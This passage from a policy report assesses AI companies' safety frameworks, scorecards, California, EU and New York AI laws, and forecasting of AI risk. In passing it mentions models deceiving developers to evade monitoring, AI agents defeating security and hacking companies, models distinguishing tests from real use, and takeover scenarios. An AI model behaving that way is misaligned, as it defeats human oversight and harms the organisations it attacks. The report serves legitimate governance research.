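Some of these gaps are technical. Nobody has a proven method for keeping control of a model that tries to deceive its developer, so a company can hardly commit to one. But lack of knowledge can't explain why only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had a formal risk committee, or why seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits of risk management. A bank or an airline could tell an AI company how to set up either one. Some companies may have a substitute, though, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

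The last column of the table is Stelling and colleagues' best argument that companies could do more. A company that copied the best existing version of every item would score 54%, three times the median, using only statements that at least one company has already published. The argument is weaker because SaferAI, as the evaluators disclose, helped write G42's framework, and G42 has the highest score for its risk committee, its outside audits and its description of the security a model needs. Some of the apparent evidence from the industry is therefore SaferAI's own advice, although G42 did agree to publish it.

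A more basic limitation is that a score based on documents will be too low if a company does more than it writes down and too high if it does less. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The evaluation also describes frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026.

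### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a questionnaire sent to the companies, with a cutoff of June 3, 2026. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights for the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

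Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On the underlying scale, where an A is worth 4.0, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. The Future of Life Institute's summary breaks the grades down by area:

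| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |

Existential safety means a company's preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, including its plans for controlling such systems. The companies did best on sharing information, where a company can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does.

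The two assessments rank some companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, because Meta's framework is worded more firmly and Google DeepMind's often leaves room for discretion. The index puts Google DeepMind ahead. Both can be right, since a company may test its models thoroughly without making firm written commitments.

Readers can't check an expert panel's grades as easily as a scoring sheet. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the seven experts disagreed, and at least one of them leads an advocacy group. But the evaluation and the index agree on the companies' main weaknesses. According to the index, the leading companies had also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but these sometimes still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits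 and a clear statement of who decides.

A third assessment covers the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. These included having their models tested and protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need to copy it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores probably make security look worse than it was, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defenses, but they do show how little an outsider could confirm.

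### How widely companies use each practice

In the table below, the 2025 entries describe what the twelve frameworks promised, as scored by Stelling and colleagues. The June 2026 entries come from the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers a different set of companies.

| Practice | What companies state or do | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Twelve companies in 2025. In June 2026, four of the nine in the index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) still had no full framework | Anyone can read the documents |
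| Procedure for release decisions | Ten of twelve scored 50% or more (2025) | The procedure, but seldom how a company applied it |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Scores from 0 to 64% (2025) | Results that companies choose to publish, plus some outside tests |
| Safeguards against misuse | Scores from 10 to 40% (2025) | Only OpenAI and G42 mentioned outside checks of these safeguards, both optional (2025) |
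| Outside audits | G42 promised annual audits and Anthropic roughly annual reviews (2025) | No company promised not to interfere with evaluators' reports (2025) |
| Binding stop conditions | Four of twelve scored 50% and none scored higher (2025). By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause | Almost nothing until a company reaches the condition |
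| Incident reporting to government | A legal duty in California since January 2026 | Reports are confidential, and the first official summary is due in 2027 |

A company can run many tests and still miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 framework was the only one that scheduled tests both by the calendar and by the amount of computing power used in training. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve made no real commitment about frequency. Most also neglected improvements made after training, such as better tools, which can make a model more capable than it was when tested.

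The outside reviews in Anthropic's 2025 framework covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is a narrow form of process accountability, because a reviewer could confirm that the company had written every report it promised without asking whether the reports were accurate about the danger. G42 also promised compliance audits, along with outside advice on its assessments. OpenAI required outside checks of its security and stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed its framework as a whole.

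Stop conditions matter most for the fourth stage of adoption, in which a procedure's result changes a decision. Even the four highest-scoring companies made only limited commitments. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model that reached its highest threshold before adequate safeguards existed, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, so the promise would not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to consider competitors' actions when deciding how strong their own safeguards had to be.

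In October 2026, members of New York's City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The representatives would not commit to automatically blocking the release of a model that failed an independent safety test, according to a news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. A company could reasonably refuse, because a test can be badly designed and the commitment would bind the company to its result anyway. But the company could meet that objection by naming the tests it trusts, or by agreeing to let an outside body decide whether a failed test was sound.

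### Three sets of legal duties

Laws now require some of what the companies used to promise voluntarily. California's SB 53, whose text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's online edition of the statutes.

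| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must write | A public framework and a report on each new model | A framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office | A public framework that goes into detail, and a report on each new model |
| What it must do | Follow its framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Follow its framework; register with the state; report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
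| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | The AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both American laws place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They also both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

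### California's law and the reward for vague promises

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company seems to meet the requirement on outside assessors if it writes that it consults them where appropriate.

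SB 53 then requires the company to follow what it has written. This makes it more demanding than a law that invites decoupling by asking only for a document, but it also gives companies a reason to write less. A company can break the law by continuing development after promising to halt if a test goes badly, but it can hardly do so if it said only that it may consider halting. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York tries to limit the problem by requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, but someone will have to decide how much detail is enough.

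SB 53 also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may weaken the commitments in its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including models it has not released.

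The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $190 million a week. If delaying a model by one week reduced that week's revenue by 1%, the company would lose $1.9 million, more than the fine. As in the contest between two cities for a grant, a penalty far below the prize does little to change the best choice. Fines for several violations could add up, though, and a public lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fine. In Europe, the same company could be fined up to $300 million.

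The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom cited recent cases, some undetected for months, in which AI agents had defeated security measures and hacked other companies. A company could argue that it did not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt. The order asked for proposals to widen the definition to cover such cases, which suggests that the state saw the same gap.

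### Europe's code

Signing the European Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories send their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, and Stelling and colleagues observe that the frameworks must meet specified criteria for managing risk. The Code thus specifies more of what a framework should contain than SB 53 does. It also calls for independent outside evaluations of a model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often, since few organizations have the skill and equipment to test the most capable models.

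The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave the Commission the power to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. By the end of 2026, the Commission had held that power for only a few months, too short a time to judge how firmly it would use it. The public also sees less than in California, because companies send the full documents to the AI Office and need to publish at most a summary.

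### New York's office

New York has put more effort into supervision than California did at first. The new office opened its registration system in November 2026, and the companies will pay its running costs in proportional shares. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a special unit to enforce the law that same month. According to 張, the state plans to bring together more than 80 researchers at a new Binghamton University research center, which will independently assess advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks.

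If the center gets access to the systems, New York will have something like Norway's outside reviewers, who recalculate an estimate instead of checking that one exists. If it sees only the frameworks, it can tell the state whether a policy is well written but not whether the company follows it. The act does not require companies to submit to an audit. It defines a critical incident as California does, so its shorter deadline applies to the same short list of events.

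Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a research institute that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Who verifies what companies report

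Defenders of SB 53 usually argue that governments know too little to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the results, and public bodies verify those disclosures.

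Oversight so far relies much more on trust than on verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law contains "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, who can be a good source, but they can report only what they happen to see. The Carnegie report is more favorable to the law but still lists basic questions that California has to settle, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also calls for stronger outside evaluation and for assurance that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

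Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how well the reporting works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is due to produce its first summary, without company names, in January 2027 or later. Until then, a low number of known reports could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that companies failed to report them.

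California took a step toward outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed two further laws. One lets the state certify independent verification organizations, which a California Assembly analysis calls "super-auditors" because they can judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. The other creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Companies have some incentive to volunteer, because an audit may help them in court if someone later sues them over harm, but those with the least to hide are the most likely to do so.

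Newsom also asked in his order whether the state could place verifiers inside the companies' laboratories to confirm the frameworks and risk assessments. The recommendations made in response came in November and are summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving that to the companies, and would require independent testing during training, development and use. It could also order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI in designing its own successors.

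These measures are still proposals, but together they would cover much of what the twelve frameworks lacked, including outside verification and a stop condition that does not depend on the company's own judgment. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would not bind any company before 2028 unless lawmakers used an emergency procedure.

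## Whether past cases can be used to estimate AI risk

Reviewers of an AI company's risk assessment need something to compare it with. For a planned railway, the obvious comparison is the record of finished railways. An AI company could reply that nothing like advanced AI has existed before, so it has no such record to consult and is not neglecting a usable method. This is the strongest defense of companies that do not use reference class methods, because it requires no assumption about their motives.

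The argument runs as follows:

1. Reference class forecasting requires past cases that resemble the new one.
2. No past case resembles advanced AI.
3. So advanced AI has no reference class.
4. Without a reference class, a company should rely on its own detailed assessment of its models.

Kahneman and Lovallo asked only for cases similar "in relevant respects", and which respects are relevant depends on what someone wants to forecast, such as a date, a cost or a failure rate. Many of these quantities have ordinary precedents even when the technology is unprecedented. For example, a company can estimate when a safety test will be finished from how long its earlier tests took, even if the model is unlike any other.

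Having no reference class is also a weak reason to trust the company's own assessment. Without precedents, nobody has been able to check whether such assessments are accurate, so the inside view becomes less reliable too. That is a reason to be more uncertain about the risk, whatever the company estimates.

People also tend to overrate how new their own project is, which Cantarelli and colleagues call "uniqueness bias". But they also quote the project scholar Graham Winch, who thinks very large projects are fairly unique, though their promoters sometimes make them more so than necessary. A company that claims novelty should therefore say which feature is new and how it changes the quantity being estimated. NASA officials set aside the failure record of unmanned rockets because the shuttle carried a crew, but they did not explain how having a crew changed the failure rate.

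### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of class

In a 2005 mailing-list argument with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no outside view of when AI will arrive" (reproduced in Hanson's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, 2005). He thought the outside view had worked for Kahneman's textbook team because anyone could see which projects to compare the textbook with. If forecasters have to invent a comparison class and already have an answer in mind, that answer will influence which class they choose.

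Hanson proposed collecting past predictions of events that the predictor called unlike anything before, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess what this class would show before collecting any data. He asked why Hanson didn't instead use all predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually an improvement, just as simple formulas often beat expert intuition.

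Three years later, Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) applied the method to the long history of growth. He counted four occasions when something began to grow much faster than anything before it: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he inferred that another jump might be due within a century or so, after which the economy would take between a week and a month to double. Because early adopters' advantage seemed to have shrunk with each jump, he also expected the gains to be spread fairly widely and did not expect anything like one AI in a basement taking over the world.

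Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because anyone who dislikes a forecast can reply with another class. The post compares three classes for AI that can improve itself:

| Reference class | Past cases | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world, proposed by another blogger | Prophecies, with an alleged success rate of 0% | Nothing dramatic happens |
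| Jumps in the rate of growth, proposed by Hanson | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy speeds up, and no single AI takes over |
| Changes in how complex things come to be designed, proposed by Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the shift from evolution to human design | The change is far larger than earlier trends suggest |

Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterward that it resembled one of these reference classes. Yudkowsky offered his own class only to show how this kind of argument works. He preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

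He also pointed out that the evidence for the outside view comes from forecasting tasks that closely resemble many earlier ones. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. The outside view's success with such tasks does not show that it works for a handful of events spread over 600 million years.

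Hanson's growth figures illustrate the difficulty of estimating from only a few past cases. As Yudkowsky summarizes them, the doubling time fell from 34 million years for animal brains to 230,000 years for human hunters, 860 years for farmers and about 15 years for the modern economy. The three jumps therefore shortened it by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57. A fourth jump within that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, somewhat longer than Hanson's own figure. But even if all the jumps were drawn from the same distribution, the fourth would have an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three, since any of the four is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. With 19 past cases, that chance would be only one in ten.

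Hanson replied in the comments that he had never proposed ending the discussion, and that inside and outside views differ only in degree. He asked both sides to examine how well their concepts, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving", had served other forecasters. This is a fair request, because people can be as selective in making a causal argument as in choosing a reference class.

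Part of the disagreement is about what "outside view" means. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists the things that AI forecasters call the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when powerful AI will arrive appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class, and suggests that people name the method they are using instead. He describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, so the three classes in the table would be better called analogies.

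Kokotajlo agrees with part of the no-precedent argument. Someone told him that forecasters must use the outside view for an AGI takeoff, a rapid rise in power once AI matches human abilities, because nobody has seen one. He called this "exactly backwards", since the outside view works best with plenty of past cases. But he still recommends reference classes where they exist. *You are moving out of your reference class*, a 2025 post, goes much further and argues that AI has made historical base rates of individual impact obsolete, so people should rethink their career plans. People could use such a broad claim to justify almost any optimistic forecast.

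None of this supports a company that concludes from its own tests that a model is safe. Hanson would distrust the detailed reasoning behind that conclusion, and Yudkowsky claims only that reasoning about causes can give weak and vague predictions.

### How fusion planners chose their comparisons

Flyvbjerg admits that new technology makes it harder to choose a reference class. He still expects the outside view to help most with projects of a kind an organization has never attempted, because optimism and misrepresentation are likely to be greatest there. If he is right, AI companies need the method most for their newest kinds of project, even though a reference class is harder to choose for those.

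The UK Atomic Energy Authority faced this problem with STEP, its program to build a prototype fusion power plant. Brown, Lux and Cowan report in *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to Fusion power plant cost estimates* that the program commissioned a reference class of more than 250 projects from many industries, worth over $600 billion in total. The program obtained median cost and time overruns from these projects and keeps those figures confidential.

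As a check, the planners looked for public data on projects of similar scale, complexity and novelty, and calculated an average uplift of 118%. They warn that this class was far smaller than the usual minimum of 20 to 30 projects. The paper also gives the rise in the cost of London's Crossrail, from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion, as 128% when it was 28%. The 118% figure therefore deserves little weight, though the procedure is still useful. Nawal, Lux and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion Power Plant Cost Modeling Uncertainties*, likewise note that early estimates based on existing technologies are highly uncertain.

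A detailed assessment was no more reliable. Brown and colleagues describe NCSX, an American fusion experiment. Outsiders had validated its early cost estimates, but the project ended early after large overruns because its builders had greatly underestimated how much manufacturing they would have to redo to meet the design's quality requirements.

The planners looked for projects that shared the features likely to drive up costs, even if those projects had nothing to do with fusion. An AI company could do the same for a new security system or a program to monitor its models. Planners can apply cost overruns from a railway to a power plant because overruns are measured as percentages. But the chance that a chemical plant explodes is much less useful for estimating the chance that an AI model helps someone build a weapon.

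### What has a record and what does not

The no-precedent argument is therefore right about some quantities and wrong about others.

| Quantity | Available cases | What they can support |
|---|---|---|
| When a safety project will finish | Earlier projects at this and other companies | A reference class forecast |
| When a model will reach a given capability | Earlier capability forecasts and their results | A reference class forecast, if the errors are reasonably stable |
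| Whether a company will later revise its risk assessment | Its assessments of earlier models | A reference class forecast, once there are enough of them |
| How often serious accidents happen | Accidents in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals | A rough comparison |
| How likely a first AI catastrophe is | None | No direct frequency |

AI capabilities can arrive much earlier than forecast, whereas construction projects tend to finish later than scheduled. In 2021 the best AI models correctly answered about 7% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters' median prediction for 2025 was 52%, but by then the best models correctly answered over 97% of a 500-question selection from the set. An error like this leaves less time than expected to prepare safeguards.

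A company could correct for such errors using its own record of past forecasts. In an invented example, a company has made 20 forecasts of how long its models would take to reach various capabilities, and knows all 20 results. It divides each actual time by the forecast time, so 0.5 means the capability arrived in half the time expected. The ratio is 0.7 or less in ten cases, 0.5 or less in four and 0.4 or less in two.

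The company now forecasts that a model will reach its next danger threshold in 20 months. Its record gives these corrected figures:

- An even chance of reaching the threshold within 20 × 0.7 = 14 months.
- A 20% chance within 20 × 0.5 = 10 months.
- A 10% chance within 20 × 0.4 = 8 months.

If the safeguards take 12 months to build, the original forecast leaves eight months to spare. Based on the record, there is a 20% to 50% chance that the model will reach the forecast point before the safeguards are finished. To have a 90% chance of finishing them in time, the company would have to build them in eight months. Otherwise it must be prepared to hold the model back.

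If the company's record includes only capabilities that have already arrived, it leaves out the slowest ones and makes progress look too fast. The 10% figure also rests on two cases, and a change in the pace of AI research could make the whole record outdated. But these weaknesses do not make the company's uncorrected estimate any better, and the company can report them alongside the forecast.

Revisions to risk assessments would be even simpler to count. If a company had judged 12 models to be low-risk and later raised its assessment of three, a reader should allow for about a one-in-four chance that the next such judgment will change. California's requirement to publish a report on each new model will help outsiders keep this count. But they would have to separate mistakes from cases where later tools had made a model more capable.

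Accident rates in other industries are less useful for estimating AI risk because they depend on particular machines and decades of safety work. Data on how people behave around hazards, such as how often staff skip a required check, may transfer better. Similarity-based forecasting, a method by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, makes use of imperfect comparisons by giving more weight to the cases most like the new one. But experts have to judge the similarity, so they can still favor the cases that give the answer they want.

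The lack of past cases makes the risk of a first catastrophe hard to estimate, because a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If each release of a model carried a 3% chance of catastrophe, 100 releases would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing without one. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 per release with the same confidence would take about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe, all equally dangerous. But AI models become more capable, so the record of early releases is a poor guide to the risk of later ones.

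Analysts can still break a catastrophe down into steps, as engineers do for spacecraft. For a biological attack, they would estimate how many people might try it, how often these attackers would get past the model's safeguards and how much the model would help them. Tests can provide data on some of these steps. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low failure rate in testing may be misleading.

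### Risk thresholds in aviation, nuclear power and AI

Aviation and nuclear regulators use such calculations to set numerical limits. Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic system failure should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Engineers then compare the risk they calculate with the limit.

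The aviation limit itself came from past cases. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one per billion flight hours for each.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, AI companies usually compare test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability that releasing the model leads to, for example, more than 50 deaths within a year. Two models with the same capabilities can carry very different risks if one has a million users and the other is available only to a few approved laboratories.

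In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Would requiring risk thresholds now help?

The main argument against a legal limit on estimated risk is that the estimates would be too unreliable to determine whether a model can be released. Estimates of how many people would attempt an attack could differ by a factor of 100, and a company could choose inputs that put its model just under the limit. NASA management's precise estimate of the shuttle's risk was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. A legal limit could also discourage companies from looking for dangers that would raise their estimates, and it could lock in a poor method while the science is still changing.

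However, a company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it states a number. How much risk is acceptable is a judgment about values, so society can decide it without AI precedents. Only estimating the model's actual risk requires evidence. Writing down the estimate would also let reviewers see which assumptions matter most and test some of them. Reviewers have much less to dispute when a company describes the risk only with a word such as "meaningful".

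These arguments favor requiring estimates before setting binding limits. A company could state a range and its assumptions for each severe risk while regulators learn how much estimates vary between independent teams. If two competent teams differ by a factor of 100, a limit on the average of their estimates would be arbitrary. Firm rules make more sense for quantities that already have a record, such as the dates when new capabilities arrive. A rule could require safeguards to be ready well before the corrected date for a new capability.

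### Forecasts required under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice calls for companies to forecast when their models will become more dangerous. Under Measure 1.1, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies divide systemic risks into tiers. For each risk with tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also use surveys, combined forecasts and estimates produced with other companies.

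This is close to the forecast in the worked example, but the measure does not require a company to compare its earlier forecasts with what happened. Companies also have considerable freedom over what they forecast. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the standard just before a release. But a company that places its next tier far away can honestly forecast that it won't reach that tier for years. It can also give a range so wide that the forecast can hardly be wrong.

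Companies could record the forecasts in their risk management frameworks. The example framework by METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. Companies must list and explain the changes in each update to their frameworks, so officials could trace how the forecasts had changed.

Someone at the European Commission's AI Office would have to do this. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that following developments at the frontier of AI was "nobody's job" at the Office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. The Code's signatories also have a taskforce that could pool forecasts. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information on the real-world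 use of models could support risk assessments.

To make the forecasts checkable, the AI Office could ask each company for the probability that it will reach its next tier within 6, 12 and 24 months, then calculate Brier scores. The drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies. If ten of them each forecast three risks over those three periods, the office would have 90 scored forecasts after two years. A sudden speedup in AI research would make most of them wrong together, so they would not be 90 independent tests. But the office would learn whether companies had expected dangerous capabilities too late, and by roughly how much.

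## What the evidence predicts for AI companies, tested against their record

The reasons promoters, factories and city governments neglect useful methods may also apply to AI companies. If they do, they lead to five predictions about which safety practices the companies will adopt and keep.

| Prediction | Mechanism | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practices that fit an existing release step spread first, and those that can stop a release lag | Inertia: cities kept better wording for letters they already sent, but dropped new letters | Companies adopt binding stop conditions as early and as widely as tests and reports |
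| Commitments loosen when they begin to bind or rivals draw level | Competition: a city that bids honestly loses the grant to one that doesn't | A company keeps a costly promise while a close rival ignores the same risk |
| Companies avoid estimates that outsiders can score | Fear of a record: managers closed prediction markets that forecast trouble with their projects | Companies publish dated, numerical forecasts and later report their errors |
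| Documents run ahead of practice where outsiders check only documents | Decoupling: hospitals filed checklists that surgical teams had not carried out in full | Inspectors with real access find that practice matches the documents |
| Better evidence alone changes little | Inertia and split incentives: a trial's result had little effect on whether a city kept the letter | A company adopts a costly practice because of a study, with no incident, law or rival pushing it |

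Three of these predictions rest on research that predates most of the AI record. The field study of city letters supports the predictions about release steps and evidence, and the checklist studies support the one about documents. The prediction about loosening relies more on hindsight. The bidding game implies that a company will avoid costs its rivals don't bear, but the detail about timing comes from watching AI companies change their policies. The prediction about scorable estimates had the weakest support from earlier research, because fear of a bad record was only a secondary reason why most forecasting programs ended. Anyone who derives these predictions in late 2026 already knows most of the record, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

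### Filters and reports before stop conditions

Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then rules that tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic assessed how well these rules had worked when it replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic counted its filters against biological weapons as a success. The filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. The company had told its staff that such safeguards were a condition of launching a model, and it switched them on in May 2025 at what it considers a reasonable cost. Some other companies have added similar filters. Filters are easy to include in a release because they add a step between the model and the customer without requiring anyone to give up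 the launch.

Anthropic had less success with the stricter safeguards for more capable models. It had left them largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later, and then concluded that a single company might be unable to provide them. Its example is a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the remaining safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It dropped the general promise to hold models back and added two reporting duties: a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals.

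So reporting grew while the stop condition shrank, as the inertia prediction implies. Technical difficulty could have produced the same result, because a company can write a report today but can't yet keep out the best state hackers. But a company doesn't need a technical breakthrough to promise to wait until a safeguard exists, so difficulty explains the missing safeguards better than it explains the missing promise.

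### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Version 3.4, from July 2026, was the ninth version of the policy in under three years, and it was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the announcement of version 3.0 give the company's reason for each change. These are the main places where it loosened a commitment:

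| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months of accumulated improvements instead of every three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough tests and better methods |
| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
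| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The threats in question do not depend much on an employee stealing a model |
| February 2026 | No general promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards | If one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

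Other changes went the opposite way. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

If companies loosen commitments when they begin to bind, the changes should come around the time the commitments take effect. One of Anthropic's did. It stopped requiring its security standard to cover sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first had to meet that standard. Its argument for the change may be right, since someone who wants help with a weapon can more easily trick a public model than recruit an employee to steal one. But the company made the change just when it would otherwise have had to protect against those insiders.

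The more important change, in February 2026, came less than nine months before Anthropic said it had reached one of its most serious thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

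On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

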